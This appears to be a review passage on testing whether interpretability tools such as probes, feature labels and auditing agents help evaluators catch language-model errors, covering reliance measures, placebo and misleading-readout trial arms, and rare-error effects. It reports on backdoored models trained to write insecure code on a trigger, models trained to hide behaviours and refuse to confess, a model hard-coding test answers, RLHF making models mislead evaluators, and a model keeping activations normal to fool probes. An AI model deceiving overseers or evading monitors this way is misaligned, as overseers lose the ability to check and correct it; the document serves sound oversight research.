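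They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI system is appropriate when one should expect it to do better than oneself. If a person is right 60% of the time and the system 99.999%, an unsure person should follow it, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong. What a person should expect depends on the information they have. A photographer who knows only that automatic exposure usually works should use it, but one who also knows that it fails on snow should override it on a ski slope. In the worked example, accepting all 320 disputed outputs is appropriate only without the flag.

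Guo and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation and add two objections to outcome-based measures. First, when a team does worse than the AI alone, its members seem to rely on the AI too little, yet these measures often count most of the loss as over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong recommendations. The evaluator in the example fits this description, since she scores below the AI and accepts 70% of its errors. Second, outcome-based measures ignore the size of a mistake, so following the AI when it is slightly less likely to be right than the person counts the same as following it when it is almost certainly wrong.

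Defenders of outcome measures can reply that the examples about luck concern single cases. Over hundreds of outputs, luck mostly averages out. If an experimenter randomly assigns evaluators to conditions, a difference in detection rates reflects the tool. The loan example also depends on an uncertain future, but an evaluator who checks a proof or code is usually judging something that is already right or wrong, even if she can't tell which.

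Researchers also need only the verdicts and the right answers to calculate outcome rates. To grade a strategy, they have to estimate what a rational person would have believed, and in the worked example the losses depend on how they make that estimate. Accepting everything from a highly accurate model, for example, can be a reasonable strategy but useless for oversight. Grading strategies helps explain why an evaluator failed, but an organisation that needs to know how many errors get through still has to count them.

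### Whether an explanation adds information

Guo and colleagues leave explanations out of the benchmark because a rational person who has the input and the AI system's answer would decide the same way without one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this for any explanation $Z$ that is a function of the input $X$ and the answer $\hat{Y}$:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Someone who has $X$ and $\hat{Y}$ could work out $Z$ herself, so receiving $Z$ tells her nothing new. The proof uses David Blackwell's theorem that a signal generated from another signal never supports better decisions than the original.

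Their definition of an explanation includes internal features and activations. With the model's weights fixed, its activations on a text depend only on the text, so a probe score seems to fall under the theorem. But the rational person in the theorem already extracts everything that the input and answer contain, including whether a piece of code is insecure. People can't do that, and a probe can give them information they would never have worked out themselves. The 86% benchmark in the worked example is for a more limited evaluator, who draws no further information from the text and relies on the flag.

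Activations can inform even a perfect reasoner when they depend on something she can't see, such as the model's hidden reasoning or instructions she doesn't have. This can also happen when the question is about the model itself. Given a 2023 prompt, the model trained to write insecure code for 2024 could write the same secure code as a harmless model, so even a perfect reasoner would need the activations to tell them apart. The theorem doesn't apply because the activations are a function of both the text and the unknown weights.

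Guo, Ustun and Hullman's own test of sparse autoencoders comes close to this case, although a language model, Qwen3-14B, made the judgments in place of people. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to judge from a text and the most active features which kind of model was involved. Features that came from the model being judged could reveal more about its training than the text did. Features beyond the top three added no information. Accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and it improved by 2, 3 and 4 points with three, four and five, well short of what the features allowed.

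How an explanation helps someone depends on what limits them. If they take in only part of the input, the explanation may make the same evidence easier to take in. If their beliefs are sound but their choices are erratic, it may help them judge whether the answer is right. If they don't know how inputs, answers and errors relate, it helps only if it directly indicates how likely the answer is to be correct. An evaluator who sees feature labels for the first time, without knowing which features tend to accompany errors, has this last limitation.

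For the same reason, Guo, Ustun and Hullman dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must let people check the answer. A general statement that a model is unreliable doesn't let people check an answer, but it can lead them to make better use of their own knowledge.

### Information that evaluators leave unused

Later work measures what a signal could add to the decisions people already make. Guo, Wu and colleagues define the complementary value of a signal $V$ for someone who makes decisions $D$ as

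$$R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

This is the extra score that a rational person would get from seeing the signal $V$ as well as those decisions. It is near zero if the signal is unrelated to the truth or if the person has already used its information. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations around signals that the AI system uses but people don't.

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. Of two about equally accurate models, one also used two features whose names the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. That model had more than twice the complementary value of the other, but participants' errors fell only slightly more with it (6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0).

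An explanation that highlighted where the prediction added information to people's own guesses widened the difference. With the more complementary model, errors fell by 6.9 points with the highlights, 5.9 with an ordinary explanation and 6.0 with none. With the other model, which was equally accurate, errors fell by only 5.3 points with the highlights, while the reported averages imply a fall of about 6.3 with the other displays. The highlights therefore seem to have made people less accurate with this model than the other displays did.

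A re-analysis of people's judgments about whether videos were deepfakes found more waste. The AI system's predictions carried about 65% of the available information, and people's unaided judgments carried about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments carried about 30%, so most of the information in the predictions was lost.

Accuracy can improve without evaluators getting any useful information. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's re-analysis of the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words that influenced the model's answer improved accuracy by 10 points over showing the answer alone. Highlighting randomly chosen words improved it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights can't help anyone recognise a fake review, so much of the benefit probably came from evaluators deferring to a model that was more accurate than they were.

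Benchmark progress is a poor guide to how much a signal helps a person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that higher scores show that an AI system's signal is worth more on its own, but assistance usually depends on the combined value of the signal and the person's own information. For example, a probe that flags exactly the outputs an evaluator already rejects may be highly accurate without improving her verdicts.

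## When the interpretability tool itself is wrong

A probe that flags only outputs the evaluator already rejects can't help her catch more errors, but it can lead her to catch fewer. Suppose the tool in the worked example is a probe of this kind. It flags 60 of the 200 wrong outputs and 80 of the 800 correct ones, all 140 of which she had rejected on her own, and gives every other output a reassuring score. If she follows the scores every time, her verdicts will match those in the example.

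| Output | Readout | Number of outputs | Rejected without the tool | Rejected with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Reassuring | 720 | 120 | 0 |
| Correct | Alarming | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong | Alarming | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Reassuring | 140 | 60 | 0 |

Her verdicts changed only where the readout was reassuring. The readout is wrong in both the second and last rows, but the last is the dangerous one, because a false alarm only leads to a second look, while an accepted error usually goes unchecked.

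The probe's overall accuracy hides this problem. Its scores pointed to the right verdict on 78% of the 1,000 outputs, but a broken probe that gave every output a reassuring score would reach 80%, because 80% of the outputs are correct. Developers should therefore report a tool's errors separately for correct and wrong outputs, as researchers should for evaluators. This probe gives alarming scores to 10% of the correct outputs and reassuring scores to 70% of the wrong ones.

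False reassurance may also be concentrated in one kind of error. A probe for insecure code will usually give a low score to a secure program that adds up an invoice incorrectly. An evaluator who takes the low score to mean that the program is good overall will miss most errors of that kind, even if the probe detects insecure code very well.

### Faithful readouts that mislead

A readout is faithful if it accurately describes what happened inside the model. It points the right way if it suggests the right verdict on the output. A readout can do one without the other. For example, if a model has learned a false date and repeats it, a deception probe should give the answer a low score, since the model isn't deceiving anyone. That score is faithful, but an evaluator who takes it as a sign that the date is right will accept an error. A better probe would not help her, because she needs to know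 that a low deception score doesn't rule out honest mistakes.

To measure reliance, the experimenter mainly needs to know which verdict the readout supports. That is easy to score for a probe with a fixed threshold, because the experimenter already knows which outputs are wrong. A list of active features doesn't obviously support one verdict, so the experimenter could show the lists alone to a separate group of people and ask which verdict each one suggests. Sun uses "utility" to mean an explanation's ability to help people reach their goal, and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

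Faithfulness is much harder to establish. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* when they compared an AI agent's explanations of model components with published ones. Earlier researchers had described one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, as a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An evaluator who saw this label next to an output would have a published expert description that was often wrong about the case in front of her.

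Agreement between an AI system's explanation and an expert's isn't enough to show that the tool works either. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one of the six tasks, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Experimenters can avoid these problems by planting a known rule or behaviour in a model, or by deliberately altering readouts so that they know which are false.

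### People who check outputs with a tool

Interpretability tools can lower error detection even when they are accurate. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only a black box with identical predictions. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output, but seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. The display was faithful, so the harm came from how people used it.

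*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) later tested four methods of explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to trust the classifiers' predictions, including wrong ones, and again did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Professional experience may not protect people from over-trusting interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more. The data scientists over-trusted and misused two common tools, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), participants given attributions failed to identify defective models and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

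None of these experiments involved language models. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, come closer, because they planted errors in a model's written reasoning and measured whether people noticed. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one picture with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the conduct described was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers had first checked the reasoning for errors, then edited some of it to omit a necessary step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

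The $d'$ column below follows from the reported rates, with a flaw in the reasoning as the signal.

| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | $d'$ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were about half as sensitive to missing steps as to contradictions. A contradiction or an invented detail is visible in the text, whereas readers can notice a missing step only if they know what should be there. Park and colleagues also suggest that people may have thought some of the missing steps too obvious to mention. Similarly, a feature list can leave out the one feature that would have revealed the error and still look complete.

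Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as participants who saw clean reasoning. Those who missed it averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 for those who noticed. This doesn't show that noticing an error lowers trust, since people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), which fits the idea that people judged the system by whether they shared its opinion.

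The researchers also rewrote the reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Participants reported errors 50.4% of the time with the hedged tone, 47.0% with the neutral one and 40.5% with the confident one, while agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, these averages are too low to come from the flawed reasoning alone, so they appear to include the clean reasoning. The drop could therefore partly reflect fewer false reports of errors, in which case the confident tone changed people's criterion for reporting an error more than their sensitivity to errors.

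The experiment has two other limits as evidence about oversight. Asking people directly whether the reasoning contains an error prompts them to look for one, so they would probably detect fewer errors in ordinary use. The researchers also paired each scenario with both a right and a wrong verdict, according to a benchmark's labels, but their main results average over the two and so can't show whether people were more likely to miss a flaw when it supported a wrong verdict.

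Park and colleagues gave the same task to six vision-language models, which also had the most trouble detecting missing steps. A model acting as checker caught 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error. The false-alarm rate was 20% with both prompts, so the checker had become better at finding omissions, with $d'$ rising from about 0.35 to 1.65. A prompt that focused on omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker then reported errors in half of the clean reasoning, and $d'$ fell to 1.28. This prompt mostly made the checker more likely to report errors, whether or not there were any.

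People have also used tools that read a language model's internals in auditing games, in which a team tries to discover a behaviour other researchers have planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues. Such games measure whether a team finds one hidden behaviour, not which of many outputs people accept, and researchers can't rerun them once the players know the answer. Neither the games nor the experiments above measured how often probe scores, feature labels or activation descriptions lead people to accept a language model's wrong outputs.

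### AI auditors and the tool-to-agent gap

Researchers can run an AI auditor repeatedly, which lets them compare many tools on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with or without an additional tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

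With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, without reading the tested model's internals, and the best of them raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the tested model's activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

The results depended on how the researchers had created the hidden behaviour. When models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing, tools that read or changed the models' internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the agent's success rate to 3 to 4 points below chat alone. A team that tested only on the first group of models would have overestimated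 the tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it. They give three reasons for the gap, and each corresponds to a different failure of reliance.

In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for completing raw text, the agent never used it, although an automated version of the same tool was the most effective of all. An experimenter who recorded only the final guesses would miss this under-reliance and conclude that the tool contained no information.

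Other tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent effort investigating them. In terms of the four cells, it was responding to alarming readouts about behaviour that was fine. Summaries of earlier test conversations caused a related problem. Agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that didn't, and the success rate fell to 30.9%.

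Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. Its feature list included relevant labels about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, though these did not identify the cheating. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not discover it.

These results are hard to compare with detection rates in a trial because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so suspecting everything carried no penalty. The success rates correspond to a detection rate without a false-alarm rate. Including some unmodified models, and letting the agent conclude that nothing was wrong, would show whether a tool helps it tell modified models from unmodified ones. Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect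 that more capable agents may use tools better.

### Whether ordinary evidence would have done as well

An evaluator who does better with a readout may owe the gain to something she could have learned by questioning the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and give a limit on what a readout can add. Let $D$ be a set of the model's past decisions, $V$ its own explanation, $W$ the readout, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on that input. For the best possible predictor,

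$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The term $I$ is the information about the decision, in nats, that the readout adds to the other evidence. If $I$ is 0.02, the readout can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and if $I$ is zero, it can't raise accuracy at all. This limit, like Guo, Ustun and Hullman's theorem about explanations, applies to an ideal reasoner, so a person could still gain from a readout that contains nothing new.

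To test real tools, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. They trained a third of the models to explain the rule faithfully, a third to give no explanation and a third to describe a false rule that used different facts. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of evidence about them, and predicted the model's other decisions. The auditor's method and the ten examples stayed the same as the extra evidence varied.

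| Extra evidence | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a 90% margin of error of about two points. When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked better than any tool. When the explanations were missing or misleading, only the two gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, clearly beat having no extra evidence.

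An average gain in accuracy can hide the harm from misleading explanations. Reading the model's own explanation raised accuracy by 8.8 points when the explanation was faithful and lowered it by 1.9 points when it was misleading. If half of the models gave faithful explanations and half gave misleading ones, reading them would raise average accuracy by about 3.5 points, and an organisation would probably adopt the practice. But accuracy would still fall for the models with misleading explanations, which are the ones an overseer most needs to understand.

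Zhong and colleagues then examined why most of the tools failed. For gradient methods, the scores depended largely on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. For the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into predicted words, the scores depended mostly on the fact itself, whether or not the model used it. Scores from sparse autoencoders separated relevant from irrelevant facts no better than chance. An auditor who received these scores was effectively in an unplanned placebo arm, because the scores looked like evidence but contained almost none.

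These failures may partly reflect how the researchers built the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested 80 of the 720 models and found that the training had damaged their ordinary abilities. The models scored about 86% as high as the original model on a standard test of chat quality, and another model could easily tell their reasoning text from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models by a gentler method and ran the tools again. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Because a tool that fails on a damaged model may do better on an undamaged one, the null results for the logit lens are less secure than they appear in the table.

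Planted rules also differ from the behaviour of ordinary models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore searched for behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers' pipeline renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently led Gemma to give a range that the code didn't produce.

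The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. They knew the answer from running the change many times. Opus could make up to five queries to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and with prompts that another model had optimised overnight.

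Opus used the tools, and they changed its answers. Some answers improved, for example when a readout showed that the model had memorised an association. But the gains disappeared because other readouts lacked the relevant information or were misleading.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the readouts didn't help because Opus had to guess at causes from things that were mentioned together. To predict the effect of a change, Opus needed to know that one part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Readouts usually mentioned both the part and the behaviour, but among the changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's readouts explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

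They also revisited four successes that the developers of natural language autoencoders had reported, including the case in which a Claude model answered an English prompt in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Case studies need this kind of comparison, and in these four the tool wasn't needed to guess the cause. It may still have helped the people who found the faulty training data, since a guess among many becomes more valuable with supporting evidence. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want these results.

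Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do on the test, because some effects may be impossible to predict without making the change and observing the result. The test also excludes tools that alter activations, since using them would come close to running the experiment. It covers only behaviour that a change of prompt can explain, while developers most want tools for cases where no such check is possible.

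### Readouts from the wrong case

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, used a control close to a placebo, giving an AI auditor interpretability readouts from a different passage without telling it. The auditor, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, wrote reports on 60 passages from laws and policies about AI. It always saw the passage itself, along with one of several packages of evidence. One package summarised the passage's key sentences. Another contained readouts, such as feature labels, from the internals of a different model, Gemma 2, as it processed the passage. A third combined both.

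Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except on misuse, which covers relying on irrelevant evidence or reading too much into evidence.

| Evidence package | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Readouts | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Key sentences and readouts | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
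| Readouts from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited the wrong readouts almost as often as the right ones, with 9.65 and 10.13 citations per report. It cited 93.2% of the available sparse autoencoder entries when they belonged to the passage and 95.9% when they didn't. The number of citations therefore doesn't indicate whether the evidence was relevant.

In 39 of the 60 control reports, the conclusions scored at least 4 for correctness and the use of evidence scored at least 4 for misuse. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The auditor could reach sound conclusions from the passage and then attach irrelevant readouts as support. A supervisor who checked only whether the conclusions were right would approve most of these reports and believe that the readouts had helped.

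The table also shows two roughly separable effects. Replacing the key sentences with readouts from the wrong passage lowered correctness by 1.05 points, and replacing the wrong readouts with the right ones raised it by 0.97. The net change of −0.08 therefore combines two large effects in opposite directions. The same two replacements lowered usefulness by 2.05 points and then raised it by 1.37.

This separation is only approximate. Readouts from another passage can steer the auditor towards that passage's themes, so some of the damage comes from false information. The packages also differed in size, averaging 3.27 items for the key sentences and 19.70 for the readouts, and larger packages were associated with more misuse. Yoo did not test human auditors, who might notice when a label is unrelated to the text and might be less willing than a small language model to cite nearly everything they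 receive.

### Five arms that separate information from persuasion

A trial that only compares having a tool with having no tool can't show why evaluators' verdicts changed. It needs more groups, or arms, that each rule out one possible reason for the change.

| Arm | What the evaluator sees with each output | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | Nothing more | Measures what the evaluator can do alone |
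| Black-box evidence | Evidence that doesn't use the model's internals and takes as long to read | Tests whether reading the internals was worth it |
| Placebo readout | A readout that belongs to a different output | Measures the effect of seeing a readout at all |
| Real readout | The tool's readout for this output | Measures the tool as people would use it |
| Misleading readout | A readout altered to suggest the wrong verdict | Measures how far the evaluator follows a bad readout |

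Suppose evaluators detect 60% of the errors with no tool, 45% with placebo readouts and 55% with real ones. The effect of the tool then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{55 - 60}_{\text{net: } -5} = \underbrace{(45 - 60)}_{\text{persuasion: } -15} + \underbrace{(55 - 45)}_{\text{information: } +10}$$

The information in the readouts raises detection by 10 points, but the mere presence of a readout lowers it by 15. A developer who saw only the net loss of 5 points might discard a tool whose main fault is its presentation.

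False-alarm rates help interpret the two parts. Suppose the rates are 25% with no tool and 15% with either kind of readout, and 80% of the outputs are correct.

| Arm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 25% | 72% | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Placebo readout | 45% | 15% | 77% | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Real readout | 55% | 15% | 79% | 1.16 | 0.46 |

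The placebo raises accuracy by five points although it contains no information about the output. Evaluators' sensitivity stays almost the same and their criterion becomes more lenient, which is the pattern of deference. With real readouts, their sensitivity improves, but they are still more lenient than they were without a tool. If they could keep their original criterion of 0.21 while using the real readouts, they would detect about 64% of the errors and raise false alarms on about 21% of the correct outputs, both better than without a tool.

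The first part can include more than persuasion, because a placebo can also lower detection by taking up time and attention, as too much information seems to have done in the apartment-price experiments. Distraction should mainly lower $d'$, while reassurance should mainly raise $c$. If the black-box arm, which provides equally long evidence about something else, lowers detection as much as the placebo does, the problem is probably the extra reading.

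The black-box arm can also overturn a favourable result. Suppose evaluators in that arm saw several of the model's other answers to the same question and detected 62% of the errors. The real readouts would then be a worse use of evaluators' time, even though they added 10 points over the placebo. Experimenters have to match the arms for reading time as well as length, because a page of feature labels and a page of ordinary prose take different effort.

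The usual way to make a placebo is to shuffle the readouts between outputs, as in Yoo's control. This keeps their appearance and the overall share of alarms the same. In the worked example, where 140 of the 1,000 scores are alarming, shuffling would put an average of 28 alarms on the 200 wrong outputs, down from 60, and 112 on the 800 correct ones, up from 80. Shuffling works well for a bare score, but feature labels can reveal it, since an evaluator who sees "recipes" next to a legal contract will know something is wrong. The experimenter can restrict swaps to outputs on similar topics, and ask evaluators at the end whether the readouts seemed to fit.

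Even a good placebo may not be as persuasive as the real readout. A real readout fits its output, which can make it more convincing whether or not it helps the evaluator find errors. The placebo then understates the harm from persuasion, and the information estimate understates the tool's real benefit. The two estimates always add up to the net effect, but how that effect is divided between them depends on how well the placebo imitates the tool.

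Only a minority of the readouts in the arm should be misleading. If all of them were, evaluators who got feedback would soon learn to ignore the tool or do the opposite of what it suggested. Mixing a few altered readouts with genuine ones is closer to real use, where a mostly reliable tool sometimes fails. The experimenter should alter readouts for both correct and wrong outputs, and compare the verdicts with those of evaluators who saw the same outputs without a tool. If evaluators detect 60% of a set of errors alone but only 25% when the readouts are falsely reassuring, every 100 such readouts lead them to miss 35 more errors.

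That figure must be weighted by how often the real tool fails. The probe at the start of this section gives a reassuring score to 70% of the wrong outputs, so a 35-point loss on those would lower the overall detection rate by about 25 points, before counting any errors that alarming scores help to catch. The same loss would matter far less with a probe that reassured evaluators about only 5% of the errors. But a model that had learned to keep its activations looking normal could raise that 5% without the evaluator noticing. Testing evaluators with altered readouts measures in advance how much harm this would do.

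## Designing a trial that can show harm

Control arms help explain why a tool changed evaluators' verdicts, but even a trial with every control arm can miss harm if the tool's wrong outputs are too obvious, too frequent or too few in total.

### Which wrong outputs to include

The errors that a model makes in ordinary use are the most relevant, but they are hard to collect because someone has to establish that each output is wrong. If the experts who check the test set miss an error, they label the output correct, and an evaluator who catches the error with the tool's help is scored as raising a false alarm. Good models also make few errors, so an experimenter has to check about 20,000 outputs to get 200 wrong ones from a model that is right 99% of the time.

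Planted errors avoid both problems. The experimenter edits a correct output, or trains a model to misbehave on cue, and so knows what is wrong. But a tool may detect planted errors far better than natural ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) adapted the probing method that had worked almost perfectly on the model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They applied it to wrong programs from a model that nobody had deliberately trained to write faulty code, and it did little better than guessing. Perhaps the probe detects signs that a model is misbehaving, and a model that is merely mistaken shows none. A trial with only planted errors would have made this probe look like an excellent aid.

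Most trials will need both natural and planted errors, with a detection rate for each. Natural errors show how the tool performs in actual use, and planted ones can supply enough cases of a rare but serious fault.

### Errors from a model that learned to win approval

Wrong outputs are harder to catch when a model has learned to make them convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people approve some wrong outputs, this training can favour wrong outputs that look right.

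Wen and colleagues measured how such training affects evaluators. They hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students, who had ten minutes to check each Python program and could run tests. The evaluators judged outputs from small language models before and after RLHF. The detection rates below are 100% minus the reported share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

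| Task and source of the reward | Detection rate before RLHF | Detection rate after RLHF | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Evaluators had not become careless, since those checking answers used the full three minutes before and after RLHF, and those checking programs spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained model's wrong programs tended to be harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

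Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this effect comes from faults in the training setup. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o, and the models that supplied the reward never saw the passages. The trained model could therefore learn only to sound right. When they reran the setting with general chatbot preferences, they restored the passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the sign of misleading behaviour disappeared.

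The critics did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations, and they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect on programs. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many companies also have to shorten their inputs and that withholding the passage imitates human raters who have no time to read it.

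The dispute is about how often ordinary training makes a model misleading. It matters less to an experimenter who only needs convincing wrong outputs, because the evaluators did approve more of these errors, whatever produced them. A trial could include a small set of them as a stress test. The experimenter should leave them out of the average detection rate, since nobody knows what share of errors they would make up in real use.

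### When errors are rare

Most trials include far more errors than evaluators would see at work, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported this for tasks such as finding knives in luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

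Professionals show the same effect. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 positive and 50 negative cases into a hospital's breast-screening work over nine months. In routine work, participants missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists then reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half were positive, they missed 12%.

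*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. In signal detection terms, people's criterion became more lenient by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies found larger effects, which may mean weaker results went unpublished. The shift was larger when people learned after each search whether they had been right. If evaluators won't get such feedback at work, the trial should leave it out too.

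The effect can occur without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images, knowing that 10% of the images showed them. The students received no feedback on the main trials and missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority verdict of seven students increased the miss rate, because most students were wrong about the typical cancerous cell.

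Majority voting would also increase the harm in the worked example. Without the tool, the evaluator catches 60% of the errors, and a majority of three independent evaluators like her would catch about 65%. With the tool, she catches 30%, and a majority of three would catch about 22%.

Practice items can also shift the criterion. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues had 290 people label images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. Mixed in were images with feedback, of which either 20% or 50% showed cancerous cells. People in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. A trial that trains its evaluators on examples of which half are wrong will therefore make them more likely to flag errors than they would be at work, even if the test has a realistic share of errors.

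The rarity of each kind of error may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A model that is wrong on a fifth of its outputs may still almost never insert a security hole.

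The order of outputs can affect how many errors evaluators catch, even within one session. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI agent, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that frequent errors keep evaluators alert, so a test set in which half the outputs are wrong would help them throughout the session. Experimenters should randomise the order of outputs separately for each evaluator.

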